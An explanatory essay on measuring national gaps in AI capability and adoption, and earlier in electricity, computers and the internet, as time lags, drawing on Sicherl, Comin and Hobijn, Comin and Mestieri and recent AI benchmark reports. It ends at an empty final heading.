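# Measuring national gaps in AI capability and adoption in units of time

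## What does it mean to be months or years behind in AI?

Researchers, companies and governments compare countries in artificial intelligence (AI) by the quality of the models each country builds and by how much its people use AI. They express the gaps as differences on a scale or as lengths of time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Fortune (2026) reported, put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Some accounts use both kinds of unit. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models about 3 percent behind, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua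 University put them "about two to three months" behind.

Most people would consider a 2.7 percent gap between two models tiny and a seven-month gap significant, but both figures could describe the same two models on the same day.

### Two distances between two curves

Two countries' progress in AI can be drawn as rising curves on a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and some measure of AI, perhaps a test score or the share of adults who use a chatbot, on the vertical axis. The upper curve, F, represents the leading country, and the lower curve, f, represents the follower. The level gap at any date t is the vertical distance between the curves, F(t) − f(t). The time lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's present position back to the leader's curve, which shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level.

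In an invented example, a leader scores 100 in January 2024, 110 in January 2025 and 130 in January 2026, when the follower scores 110. The level gap in January 2026 is 20 points. The time lag is 12 months, because the leader first reached 110 in January 2025. This is the backward-looking lag, which is t minus the date when the leader's score F first reached the follower's current score f(t).

The horizontal line can also run the other way, from the leader's present score to the date when the follower will reach it. Its length is then the forward-looking lag: the date when f will reach F(t), minus t. In the example, the follower needs 20 more points to reach 130. The forward-looking lag is 12 months if the follower gains 20 points a year and 24 months if it gains 10. The scores up to January 2026 don't determine how fast it will improve.

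Both lags come from dividing the level gap by a speed. The backward-looking lag uses the leader's past speed, and the forward-looking lag uses the follower's future speed. A lag can therefore change by a larger proportion than the level gap does. Had the follower scored 105 instead of 110, the level gap would have been 25 points instead of 20, an increase of 25%. The backward-looking lag would have been about 18 months instead of 12, an increase of 50%, because the leader was improving slowly when it passed 105 around the middle of 2024.

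Catching up takes longer than reaching the leader's current score, because the leader keeps improving. Suppose that in January 2026 the follower scores 110 and the leader 130, and that the follower then gains 30 points a year and the leader 20. The follower reaches 130 after eight months but draws level only after two years, when both score 170. If both gain 20 points a year, the follower is always 12 months from the leader's current score and never catches up.

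Two models show why the direction matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, and R1 crossed several of the score thresholds that o1-preview had been first to cross. The 4.3 months between the releases were the forward-looking lag in September and the backward-looking lag in January, but nobody could have known the figure in September. The analysis therefore dates each gap to the day when the open model closes it. Any lag quoted for today is either backward-looking or a forecast. A backward-looking lag of seven months does not mean that the follower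 will catch up in seven months, though people who hear "seven months behind" tend to think so.

### Sicherl's time distance

The general idea is about half a century old. The Slovenian economist Pavle Sicherl (1973), in *Time-Distance as a Dynamic Measure of Disparities in Social and Economic Development*, offered the horizontal distance as a way of measuring inequality between groups or countries. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, worked out the backward-looking and forward-looking versions (in his terms "ex-post" and "ex-ante") and tied them to ordinary measures. For two quantities that grow at steady percentage rates, the rule is

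time lag = ln(R) / r

where R is the leader's level divided by the follower's, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is a growth rate: the leader's for the backward-looking lag, the follower's for the forward-looking one. With a leader 37 percent ahead, growth of 5 percent a year gives a lag of about six years. Growth of 2 percent a year gives almost sixteen. The ratio is the same in both cases, so slow growth alone makes the lag longer.

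Sicherl's example was hourly pay in Finnish manufacturing, adjusted for inflation, with men as the leader and women as the follower.

| Year | Men's pay above women's | Years since men first earned women's present pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 43% | 11 |
| 1976 | 37% | 7 |
| 1981 | 31% | 11 |

The percentage gap shrank throughout, but the lag shrank and then returned to where it had started, because men's pay grew by about 5 percent a year up to 1976 and then stood still for five years. Women's pay rose slightly over those five years, but by less than men's pay had gained in five years of earlier growth, so the lag lengthened. At the 1.3 percent a year that Sicherl projected for women's pay, his formula gives a forward-looking lag of about 21 years in 1981, compared with a backward-looking lag of 11 years.

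After 1976, Finnish women narrowed the gap with men even though their lag in years grew, so it would be odd to conclude from the longer lag that they lost ground. Sicherl thought the time measure should supplement the usual ones, not replace them.

### Why count in time at all

One advantage of measuring gaps in years is that indicators with different units can be compared. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, found that in 1997 Italy was 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in income per head, while Slovenia was 1.6 years ahead of Italy in internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) per inhabitant. In their survey *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) convert kilowatt-hours and numbers of computers into years behind the United States for the same reason.

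The other attraction of time lags is that they can stay the same when the scale changes, which matters more for AI because its scales are arbitrary. Arena scores, for example, have no natural zero. If Arena's operators added 1,000 points to every model's score, the American lead of 2.7 percent would drop to about 1.6 percent, even though no model had changed. Sicherl pointed out in 1987 that a lag read directly from dated records is unaffected by any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Squaring all the scores in the invented example raises the leader's advantage from 18 percent to 40 percent, but the date when the leader first matched the follower's score is still January 2025.

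Measuring a gap in time still requires agreement on which model is better, and different tests rank models differently. *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, probably because developers of open models have trained on the public questions, knowingly or not.

A month also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It found that the frontier (here, the most capable models released to the public) has risen by 14 points a year on that index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. An 8-point gap therefore equals about seven months at the faster pace and 16 months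 at the slower. Even the faster pace can overstate the lag. When Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January 2026 on, the average gap was 8 points but the average lag was only four months, probably because the frontier had recently risen faster than its trend, or in large jumps.

### Where the measure breaks down

A lag measured in years can mislead when the leader's curve goes flat, as in Finland. If neither the leader nor the follower changes, the lag still grows by a year every year. Shares of users tend to flatten because they cannot pass 100 percent. Two countries at 97 and 98 percent might be five years apart by this measure, though a visitor to both would notice no difference. If the leader's curve dips and recovers, it passes the same level more than once, so the definition above specifies the first time.

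The AI frontier stays flat between releases and jumps when a better model comes out, so a trailing model's score usually falls between those of two successive frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 notes that matching the trailing model to the frontier model just above it makes the lag too short, while matching it to the one just below makes the lag too long. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of models and compare those. This removes the jumps, but the answer then depends on the shape of the line.

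A lag also loses its meaning when the follower overtakes the leader. In Sicherl's internet data, Estonia trailed Slovenia by about five months in 1996 and led it by well over a year in August 1999. Once Estonia was ahead, Slovenia had not yet reached its level, so the lag had to be measured as Slovenia's behind Estonia. In AI, whether the follower has overtaken depends on the measure. The Stanford report, according to China Daily, found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. But on Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

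Lags are also hard to measure when the records start too late. Slovenia had 8.2 internet hosts per 10,000 people in 1994. Finland already had 65.2 in 1993, the first year in the data, so Sicherl had to leave Finland's lead for 1994 blank. Very long lags have the same problem. Comin and Mestieri report that most of sub-Saharan Africa had incomes per head in 2000 that the United States last had in 1820, a lag of at least 180 years.

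### Three gaps between countries

A country can trail in AI in three ways, and each has its own lag.

When newspapers say a country is behind in AI, they usually mean the gap in frontier capability, which is the gap between the country's best model and the best in the world. Measured in time, this gap is the frontier-capability lag. It doesn't measure how widely people in the country use AI, just as a national record in the 100 metres doesn't measure how many people run.

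Diffusion is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. If 80 percent of adults in one country have a bank card and 40 percent do in another, the second country's diffusion lag is the time since the first country was at 40 percent. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country.

Usage intensity is how much of a technology a country uses per person. Comin and Mestieri use payment cards to explain how it differs from diffusion. Card payments per inhabitant equal the share of people with a card multiplied by the number of payments per cardholder. Two countries where 80 percent of people hold cards have the same diffusion. If cardholders make 50 card payments a year in one country and 200 in the other, the countries make 40 and 160 payments per inhabitant. This fourfold difference is a usage-intensity gap, which the usage lag expresses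 in years. With AI, usage can vary much more from one user to another. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as one user, and so does a programmer who runs several AI systems all day.

A country can be behind in building AI but ahead in using it, because the two require different things. Developers need vast computing power to train and run a frontier model. A person needs little more than an internet connection to use one, and a firm without its own frontier model can rent a foreign one or run an open-weight one. Microsoft estimates that only seven countries have frontier-level models, with the United States first, China 5.3 months behind and South Korea 5.9 months behind, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the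 United Arab Emirates had the highest share of AI users at the end of 2025, at 64.0 percent, followed by Singapore at 60.9 percent. Neither is among the seven countries with frontier-level models. The United States ranked 21st in the first quarter of 2026, at 31.3 percent, according to the Korean news site Digital Today.

How much a country's low ranking in AI matters depends partly on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which most of the economy uses and which leads to further inventions. Most of the countries that grew rich with electricity did not invent the dynamo, so a country may be able to benefit from AI without leading its development.

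Microsoft's figures are not enough to calculate how many months the United States trails the Emirates in AI diffusion. An earlier edition, the *AI Diffusion Report*, already had the Emirates at 59.4 percent, so they passed the US level of 31.3 percent on some earlier, unknown date.

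## How long did electricity, computers and the internet take to reach each country?

Missing early records also make it hard to say when older technologies arrived. Economists rarely know who first used electricity in a country, and a single early user would not mean much. They usually have annual totals, such as kilowatt-hours generated or computers in use, which may begin years after the technology arrived.

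In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used such totals to estimate when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. An earlier version of the paper (2008) puts the average at 47 years and gives figures for each technology. Both averages are adoption lags, measured from the date of invention rather than from adoption in a leading country, so even the inventor's own country can have one.

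### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

A country that generated little electricity in 1950 might have adopted it late, or adopted it early and used little of it. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by how growth in generation slows down, but not by the amount generated alone.

Comin and Mestieri plot electricity output on a logarithmic scale for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya. Each country's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, and the four look like one curve shifted sideways and up or down. Comin and Hobijn assume that, for each technology, all countries share one such curve. A country's curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if something such as low productivity or expensive equipment makes the country use less of it after it arrives.

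A simplified example shows how to tell the two movements apart. Suppose that, after allowing for income and a general trend, a country's electricity output is proportional to the number of years since electricity arrived. Output then grows by 20 percent between the fifth and sixth years, by 10 percent between the tenth and eleventh, and by 2 percent between the fiftieth and fifty-first. If output grew by 10 percent from 1930 to 1931, electricity must have arrived in 1920. A neighbour that generates half as much every year has the same growth rates, so its estimated date is also 1920.

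Comin and Hobijn explain the slowdown by treating a technology as a stream of new versions. A country with two versions of a machine gains a lot from a third, but a country with fifty gains little from one more. The equation they fit to the data is

log(use) = a + log(GDP) + b × t + c × [0.3 × ln(t − T) − 0.7 × log(GDP per head)]

where t is the year, T is the year of arrival, and GDP is the size of the economy. The constant a moves the curve up or down, and b is a steady trend. The GDP terms allow for the fact that a richer country buys more of everything but also pays higher wages to produce it. The numbers 0.3 and 0.7 come from other data on the American economy. Once the equation has allowed for income, only the term ln(t − T) bends the curve, and c sets how strongly.

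Comin and Hobijn first fit this equation to American data, which they consider the most reliable, to find b and c for each technology. They then keep b and c fixed and, for each of the other countries, find the a and T that best match its annual figures. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

Comin and Hobijn count the spread of merchant steamships and motor ships from an American patent of 1788. The method estimates that these ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan's date is 33 years later than Argentina's, even though Japan had more tonnage, because its curve is steeper. But the equation fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet. A fleet that grows back after a war also has a steep curve, so 1901 may be too late.

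Many other estimates are unusable. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of a country and a technology, but kept 836. Most of the discarded estimates placed a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. This can happen when the figures are noisy or begin so late that the curve is already nearly flat. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war disrupted the usual pattern.

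### Estimates for the three technologies

Two later studies used versions of the same method. The survey by Comin and Mestieri covers 25 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives average adoption lags in years. Its fourth column shows the range after leaving out the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of cases.

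| Technology | Counted from | Comin and Hobijn (2008) | Range without extremes (2008) | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 25–74 | 48 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 10–17 | 16 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5–11 | 7 | 6 |
| All technologies in the study | | 47 | 9–101 | 44 | 41 |

The studies report similar average lags for computers and the internet, but their averages for electricity differ by as much as nine years. The studies kept different sets of countries and fitted the common curve differently, so the estimated electricity lag for any one country could easily be wrong by a decade.

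For Japan, the tables in Comin and Hobijn imply that electricity arrived in about 1907, personal computers in 1984 and the internet in 1990. The American dates are about 1902, 1981 and 1988.

The American date for electricity looks odd because Comin and Hobijn count from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York. If arrival meant the first appearance of a technology, the American lag would be zero. But in their model, a country runs the same number of years behind on every version of a technology, including later improvements. A lag of 20 years means that American electricity output grew as if each improvement had taken 20 years to come into use. These dates are therefore a better guide to how promptly a country took up a technology over the whole period than to when the technology was first used there.

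The lag depends more on the technology than on the country. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in Comin and Hobijn's lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent. A country's position relative to others also varies by technology. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan got electricity about ten years later than the average country, but they got personal computers at about the average time and the internet a year earlier than average. Latin American countries got electricity four years earlier than average and computers two years later.

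### Late adoption and income

Late adoption can make a country poorer because the country produces with older, less productive methods. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least 25 percent of the differences in income per person between countries.

In the 2008 version's calculation, productivity grows by 1.4 percent a year, so a country that adopts everything a year later is 1.4 percent less productive. Lower productivity also reduces investment, which brings the loss of income to 2 percent. A country that adopts everything 30 years later than the United States would then be about 45 percent poorer. Comin and Hobijn compared the income gaps that the adoption lags would produce with the actual gaps in 123 countries, and the lags accounted for about a quarter of them.

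They think the true share may be larger, because many poor countries have no usable data on the oldest technologies. Those technologies tend to have the longest lags, so the average lags for poor countries are probably too short. But the calculation assumes that late adoption causes low income. If poverty also delays adoption, which seems likely, some of that quarter is due to whatever made the countries poor in the first place.

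*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) attributes a significant part of the growing income gap between countries to delays in adopting technologies in the nineteenth century, and to how intensively countries used technologies after they arrived in the twentieth.

### Do later inventions arrive sooner?

In the table, the lag falls from about 50 years for electricity to less than ten for the internet. Comin and Hobijn find the same pattern across all 15 technologies. On average, a technology invented ten years after another has an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

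The lag can't keep falling by a fixed number of years per decade, because it would reach zero. A fall of 4.3 years per decade from the internet's eight-year lag would bring it to zero for technologies invented in about 2002. But Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of seven years for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which date from 2001.

It makes more sense to model the lag as shrinking by a percentage than by a fixed number of years. Comin and Mestieri find that for each year later a technology was invented, the lag is about 0.8 percent shorter in 17 rich countries (the Western ones and Japan) and 1.1 percent shorter elsewhere. According to their fitted lines, a technology invented in 1820 typically took 39 years to reach the rich countries and 88 to reach the others, while one invented in 1983 took about 10 and 14 years. The gap between the two groups thus fell from almost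 50 years to about four.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, compared how much of each technology countries had, rather than when it arrived. They found that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones.

The WIPO paper adds six newer technologies. For each one, the table shows the event from which Fink and colleagues count the lag, and the number of countries with usable estimates out of all those with data.

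| Technology | Counted from | Average lag in years | Usable countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954, silicon solar cell at Bell Labs | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Wind power | 1978, large turbine in Denmark | 23 | 32 of 53 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991, launch in Finland | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001, launch in Japan | 7 | 43 of 87 |
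| 4G mobile networks | 2009, launch in Norway | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Solar power is a large exception to the trend. Its average lag in the same study was 39 years, longer than that of cars, which were invented 69 years earlier. The year of invention accounts for a little under half of the variation in the logarithm of Fink and colleagues' lags, so it is a weak predictor of how quickly any one technology will spread.

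They also report that the decline has sped up, from 0.9 percent per year of invention date for technologies invented before 1990 to 5.7 percent for later ones. But the later group contains only the three generations of mobile networks, and just 12 of its 90 observations come from advanced economies. The paper's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which doesn't match the paper's results, where the only such technologies, 3G and 4G, have lags of seven and two years.

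### Short records and missing countries

Recent technologies have not existed long enough to show long lags. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and their sample includes only countries with more than ten annual figures. This excludes any country that got the internet after the early 1990s, so no internet lag could be much longer than ten years, and the longest are about 11. The average lag of eight years comes from a sample of only 60 countries, all of which got the internet early.

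To get around this problem, one can count how many countries a technology reached within a fixed time. By Comin and Hobijn's estimates, personal computers reached almost all of the 70 countries in the computer sample within 20 years of 1973, while electricity reached only about nine of the 93 countries in the electricity sample within 25 years of 1882. Comin and Hobijn discarded the electricity estimates for another 44 countries. Even if electricity had reached all of those within 25 years, the total would be about 53, still fewer than for computers. Countries left out of the computer sample because they got computers too late can't lower the computer count.

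Computers did reach countries faster than electricity, although the short record for computers probably exaggerates the difference in average lags. The earlier fall in the average lag, from 118 years for steamships and motor ships to 34 for passenger aviation, is also fairly reliable because the aviation records cover a century after the Wright brothers' first flight.

Missing countries distort the figures for older technologies too, but in the opposite direction. Poor countries were probably among the last to get railways and telegraphs, but they often lack usable records for them. The true average lags were therefore probably longer than the estimates, so the estimates probably understate how much lags have shortened over time.

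The mobile figures are the least reliable. The data on 2G begin in 2000, nine years after its launch, so in many countries they probably miss the steep early part of the curve that the method relies on. Fink and colleagues could use only about a fifth of the countries. In a tenth of the countries, the estimated arrival of 4G is at least a year before its commercial launch, so an error can be as large as the average lag of two years. The data also count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

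### Choosing the invention date

An adoption lag also depends on the start date chosen for the technology. Comin and Hobijn date the internet from 1983, when it adopted the TCP/IP communication rules. Its forerunner, ARPANET, connected its first computers in 1969, and counting from that year would lengthen the average lag from eight years to 22. The lag would fall to zero if the count started in 1991, when the World Wide Web opened to the public.

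Fink and colleagues' choice of starting dates makes the newest technologies look especially fast. They count solar power from a laboratory invention and electric cars from a prototype, but mobile networks from the first commercial service. If they had counted 2G from the first call on a portable cellphone, in 1973, its lag would have been 26 years instead of eight. Operators could also add 4G to existing mobile networks, whereas electricity needed power stations and wires. Generative AI likewise runs over existing internet connections. Fink and colleagues report that within a month of its launch, the American share of worldwide traffic had fallen from more than 70 percent to around 25 percent.

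The gap between two countries' adoption dates doesn't depend on when the technology was invented, because a different invention date would change both adoption lags equally. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan got electricity about five years after the United States, personal computers three years after and the internet two years after. For sub-Saharan Africa, they estimate average delays behind the United States of about 49 years for electricity, six for personal computers and four for the internet. The electricity average covers 24 African countries, but the internet average covers only three.

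## How far behind were countries in how much they used these technologies?

A country can get a technology only a few years after the United States and still have very little of it. The economist David Weil argued that countries probably differ much less in technology than in income. He reasoned that if technology explained India's low income, India would be using what the United States used 100 years ago, yet Indian producers have computers and mobile phones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito reply in *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006) that it also matters how many computers and phones India has.

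Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured use per person of ten technologies. For each technology and country, they counted the years since the United States last had the same level of use. Their data cover 185 countries, but at most 145 for any one technology.

### Uruguay in 1990

In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had last produced in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years.

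If a country's figure falls between two American ones, Comin and colleagues draw a straight line between those two to estimate when the United States was at the same level. Suppose the United States produced 2,000 kilowatt-hours per person in 1948 and 2,400 in 1950, and another country produced 2,100 in 1990 (these numbers are invented). The other country's figure is a quarter of the way from 2,000 to 2,400, so the matching date is 1948.5 and the lag is 41.5 years. If American use passed the same level twice, they count from the later date, which gives the shorter lag.

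A country's usage lag can change long after a technology arrives, so Uruguay's 41-year lag does not mean that electricity arrived there 41 years late. The lag grows whenever a country adds less use per year than the United States did at the same level of use. Between 1950 and 1990, a country whose income lag stayed the same typically fell about 13 years further behind in electricity use.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

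The table gives the usage lag of the median country for six of the ten technologies. The last column shows how closely countries' usage lags match their lags in income per head, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

| Technology | Year | Countries | Median lag (years) | Years since invention | Correlation with income lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landline telephones | 1970 | 108 | 70 | 94 | 0.80 |
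| Electricity | 1970 | 124 | 59 | 88 | 0.83 |
| Cars | 1990 | 127 | 74 | 105 | 0.68 |
| Personal computers | 2002 | 127 | 20 | 29 | 0.80 |
| Internet | 2002 | 123 | 8 | 19 | 0.87 |
| Mobile phones | 2002 | 145 | 8 | 29 | 0.82 |

In 1970, more than half of the countries were over 50 years behind the United States in electricity production per person. They produced less than the roughly 526 kilowatt-hours per person needed to keep a 60-watt bulb lit all year. In 2002, a third of the countries had fewer computers per person than the United States had in 1981. Also in 2002, 51 of the 123 countries with internet data were at least nine years behind the United States in internet use, while Australia, Canada, Denmark, Singapore and Sweden were ahead of it.

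The lags are shorter for newer technologies, but a usage lag can't be longer than the technology has existed. The median lag for computers was 69 percent of the time since their invention, about the same as for electricity in 1970 (67 percent). By that comparison, computers had spread no more evenly than electricity, but mobile phones had spread more evenly, with a median lag of 28 percent of their age. Comin and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the lags for new technologies would stay short.

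The internet figures count people with access, so they measure how widely the internet has spread more than how intensively people use it. The electricity figures come closer to measuring intensity of use because they count all the power a country produces, but they overstate use in countries that export electricity.

### Do the lags follow income?

Comin and colleagues calculated income lags in the same way. In 2000, income per head was 14 years behind the United States in France and Japan, 60 years behind in Mexico and 106 years behind in China. The correlation between usage lags and income lags averaged 0.76 across the ten technologies. Among countries less than 50 years behind in income in 1970, usage lags for electricity, telephones and tractors were generally at least as long as income lags.

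The usage lags for different technologies also correlate, at 0.79 on average, even when the technologies are decades apart. Countries that were far behind in electricity in 1950 tended to be far behind in computers in 2002, with a correlation of 0.82. In the first version of the paper, Comin and colleagues name four exceptions, all of which grew rich between those years.

| | Years behind in electricity, 1950 | Years behind in computers, 2002 |
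|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 36 | 5 |
| Hong Kong | 44 | 5 |
| Singapore | 42 | 0 |
| South Korea | 48 | 2 |

Comin and colleagues infer that differences in technology use might account for much of the difference in productivity between countries. The correlations fit that view, but, as with adoption lags, low income could also be the cause of low technology use. The four exceptions don't show which caused the other, because income and computer use rose together in all of them.

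### Where the American record runs out

The method requires only one figure from each follower but a long record from the leader. For the first version of the paper, Comin and colleagues had American figures starting in 1902 for electricity, 1981 for computers and 1990 for the internet. They therefore could not measure lags longer than 68 years for electricity in 1970, or 21 years for computers and 12 years for the internet in 2002.

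The revised version assumes that American use was zero in the year of invention and draws a straight line from there to the first recorded figure. This allows longer lags, but for the third of countries with the fewest computers, the lag now depends on assumed figures for the years between 1973 and 1981. American use probably grew slowly at first and then faster. If so, the straight line shows American use reaching each level too early, which makes the lags too long.

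Income lags have the same weakness. With American income figures from 1820 on, Comin and colleagues could say only that Taiwan's lag shrank by more than 106 years between 1950 and 2000. With figures going back to 1600, they found it shrank by 148 years, from 172 to 24.

The method does not measure how far ahead a country is if it uses a technology more than the United States ever has. In 2002, 32 countries had more mobile phones per person than the United States, including almost all of Western Europe. Comin and colleagues give these countries a lag of zero, whether they were slightly or far ahead. One could reverse the comparison, as Sicherl did with Slovenia and Estonia, but that requires a long record for each country that is ahead. One could also replace the United States with whichever country leads in each technology, but then "20 years behind" in computers and "20 years behind" in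 phones would refer to different countries. Anyone who applies the method to AI faces the same choice, because the United States does not have the highest share of AI users.

### Separating late arrival from light use

A country can lag in its use of a technology because the technology arrived late, because people there use it less once it has arrived, or both. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri separate these two effects for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

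Comin and Hobijn used their equation to date arrivals. Comin and Mestieri also use a version of it to measure intensity, from the height of each country's curve (a) and the strength of its bend (c):

log(intensity) = (a − a_West) / c + 0.0035 × (D − D_West)

where D is the country's adoption lag in years, and a_West and D_West are averages for the 17 rich countries, here called Western. A country that gets a technology late uses older versions of it, which lowers its curve. The second term removes that effect, so that late arrival doesn't count as low intensity too. For a country whose adoption lag is 40 years longer than the Western average, this raises the intensity figure by about 15 percent.

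For most technologies, Comin and Mestieri take the common shape of the curve from American, British and French data. Of the 1,841 country-technology pairs they had data for, 1,189 gave usable estimates. When they let the curve's bend differ between countries, it was statistically indistinguishable from the common bend in 94 percent of cases.

Older studies of diffusion usually fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises to a fixed ceiling. An S-curve suits the share of people who use a technology, but use per person can keep growing. In their survey, Comin and Mestieri describe a test of the S-curve on 3,921 country-technology pairs, using measures that include intensity of use. The curve fitted badly in 53 percent of the pairs.

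The average country in the sample, including Western ones, used these technologies 47 percent as intensively as the Western average. The figure is 48 percent for electricity, 55 percent for personal computers and 47 percent for the internet, compared with 83 percent for cotton spindles and 27 percent for cars.

Comin and Mestieri scale intensity to fit a model of productivity in which a 1 percent rise in intensity raises a technology's output by about 4.6 percent if nothing else changes, so these percentages are not ratios of use per person. For example, an intensity of 48 percent for electricity does not mean that a country generates 48 percent as much electricity per person as a Western country.

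### Arrival converged and intensity diverged

The gap in arrival times between Western countries and the rest almost closed, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Relative to the West, intensity elsewhere was about 0.5 percent lower for each year later a technology was invented. On the fitted line, non-Western intensity falls from 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to 24 percent for one invented in 1983.

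All the alternative estimates that Comin and Mestieri tried show a trend in the same direction, ranging from 0.37 to 0.89 percent a year. But the year of invention accounts for only 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West. The averages for single technologies also look more like a drop in the late nineteenth century than a steady decline. Intensity is fairly high for everything invented before 1860, from spindles to the telegraph. It is much lower for telephones, cars and tractors, and somewhat higher again for computers and the internet. Comin and Mestieri considered a single drop around 1860 but found that a straight line fits better.

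Fink and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data and a few more technologies. They found a smaller decline of 0.29 percent a year in developing countries for technologies invented before 1990. The trend reversed for later technologies, and the intensity of 4G was 35 percent higher in developing countries than in advanced ones. But the later technologies are all mobile networks, for which the data measure coverage rather than use.

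### Per person or per dollar

The size of a usage gap also depends on whether usage is measured per person or per dollar of income. Suppose one country has an income of $50,000 per person and 500 computers per 1,000 people, while another has $5,000 and 50 computers. The first country has ten times as many computers per person, but both have the same number per dollar of income.

Fink and colleagues write that it took Vietnam until 1994 to have as many computers per person as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. But the graph they cite shows computers relative to GDP. Because Vietnam's income was much lower, it would still have had far fewer computers per person in 1994 than the United States had in 1980.

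Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measure use per person, while Comin and Mestieri estimate intensity of use after allowing for GDP. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended the same historical data and mostly used per-person figures. They found strong convergence in technologies consumed directly, such as vaccines and washing machines, and slower, partial convergence in production technologies.

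This can be consistent with the finding that intensity diverged, because the two studies measure use differently. Comin and Mestieri give each country a single intensity for each technology over the whole period. Their result means that poor countries fall further short of the West with newer inventions than with older ones. Kenny and Yang follow use over time, and the gap in any one technology can shrink as that technology ages.

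For some technologies, neither population nor GDP is the obvious thing to divide by. A country with few farmers needs few tractors, even if its farms are advanced. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito got very similar results when they counted tractors per farm worker instead of per person, though they had the per-worker data for far fewer countries.

### How much of the income gap does this explain?

Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. To find out how much of the growth in this gap could be due to technology, Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth. They assume the best available technology would have allowed incomes to grow by 0.2 percent a year before 1765 and by 2 percent a year afterwards. In the model, each group of countries benefits from the faster progress according to its adoption lags and intensity.

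In the simulation, the income gap grows 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew 3.9-fold, so Comin and Mestieri conclude that the spread of technology accounts for about 75 percent of the divergence. They also ran the model with one or both of the trends switched off.

| What changes over time in the model | Growth of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Neither adoption lags nor intensity | 2.1-fold |
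| Adoption lags only | almost none |
| Intensity only | 3.5-fold |
| Both | 2.95-fold |

When neither adoption lags nor intensity of use changes, the gap still doubles, because poor countries start to benefit from the Industrial Revolution about 80 years later than the West. Shorter adoption lags alone would have reversed nearly all of this increase by 2000. In the full simulation, late arrival causes about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use cause the other half.

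The model ends with Western incomes 7.4 times those of the rest, close to the actual 7.2. But the match is partly luck, because the model starts with a gap of 2.5 instead of 1.9 and then widens it too little. It also underestimates growth in the nineteenth century, at 0.8 percent a year in the West compared with an actual 1.2 percent.

Part of the agreement may also be built into the method. Comin and Mestieri did not fit their estimates to income growth, but their equation for estimating intensity includes GDP per head. If two countries use the same amount of a technology relative to GDP, the poorer one gets a lower intensity figure. When Comin and Mestieri let demand for technology rise by a larger percentage than income, their model explains 67 percent of the divergence instead of 75 percent.

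Comin and Mestieri do not know why intensity diverged. They checked whether newer technologies need more capital, or whether their products are harder to trade, and found no clear pattern. Differences between countries don't easily explain it either, because geography has hardly changed in 200 years and the quality of institutions has become more similar.

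## How is a lag at the AI frontier measured in months?

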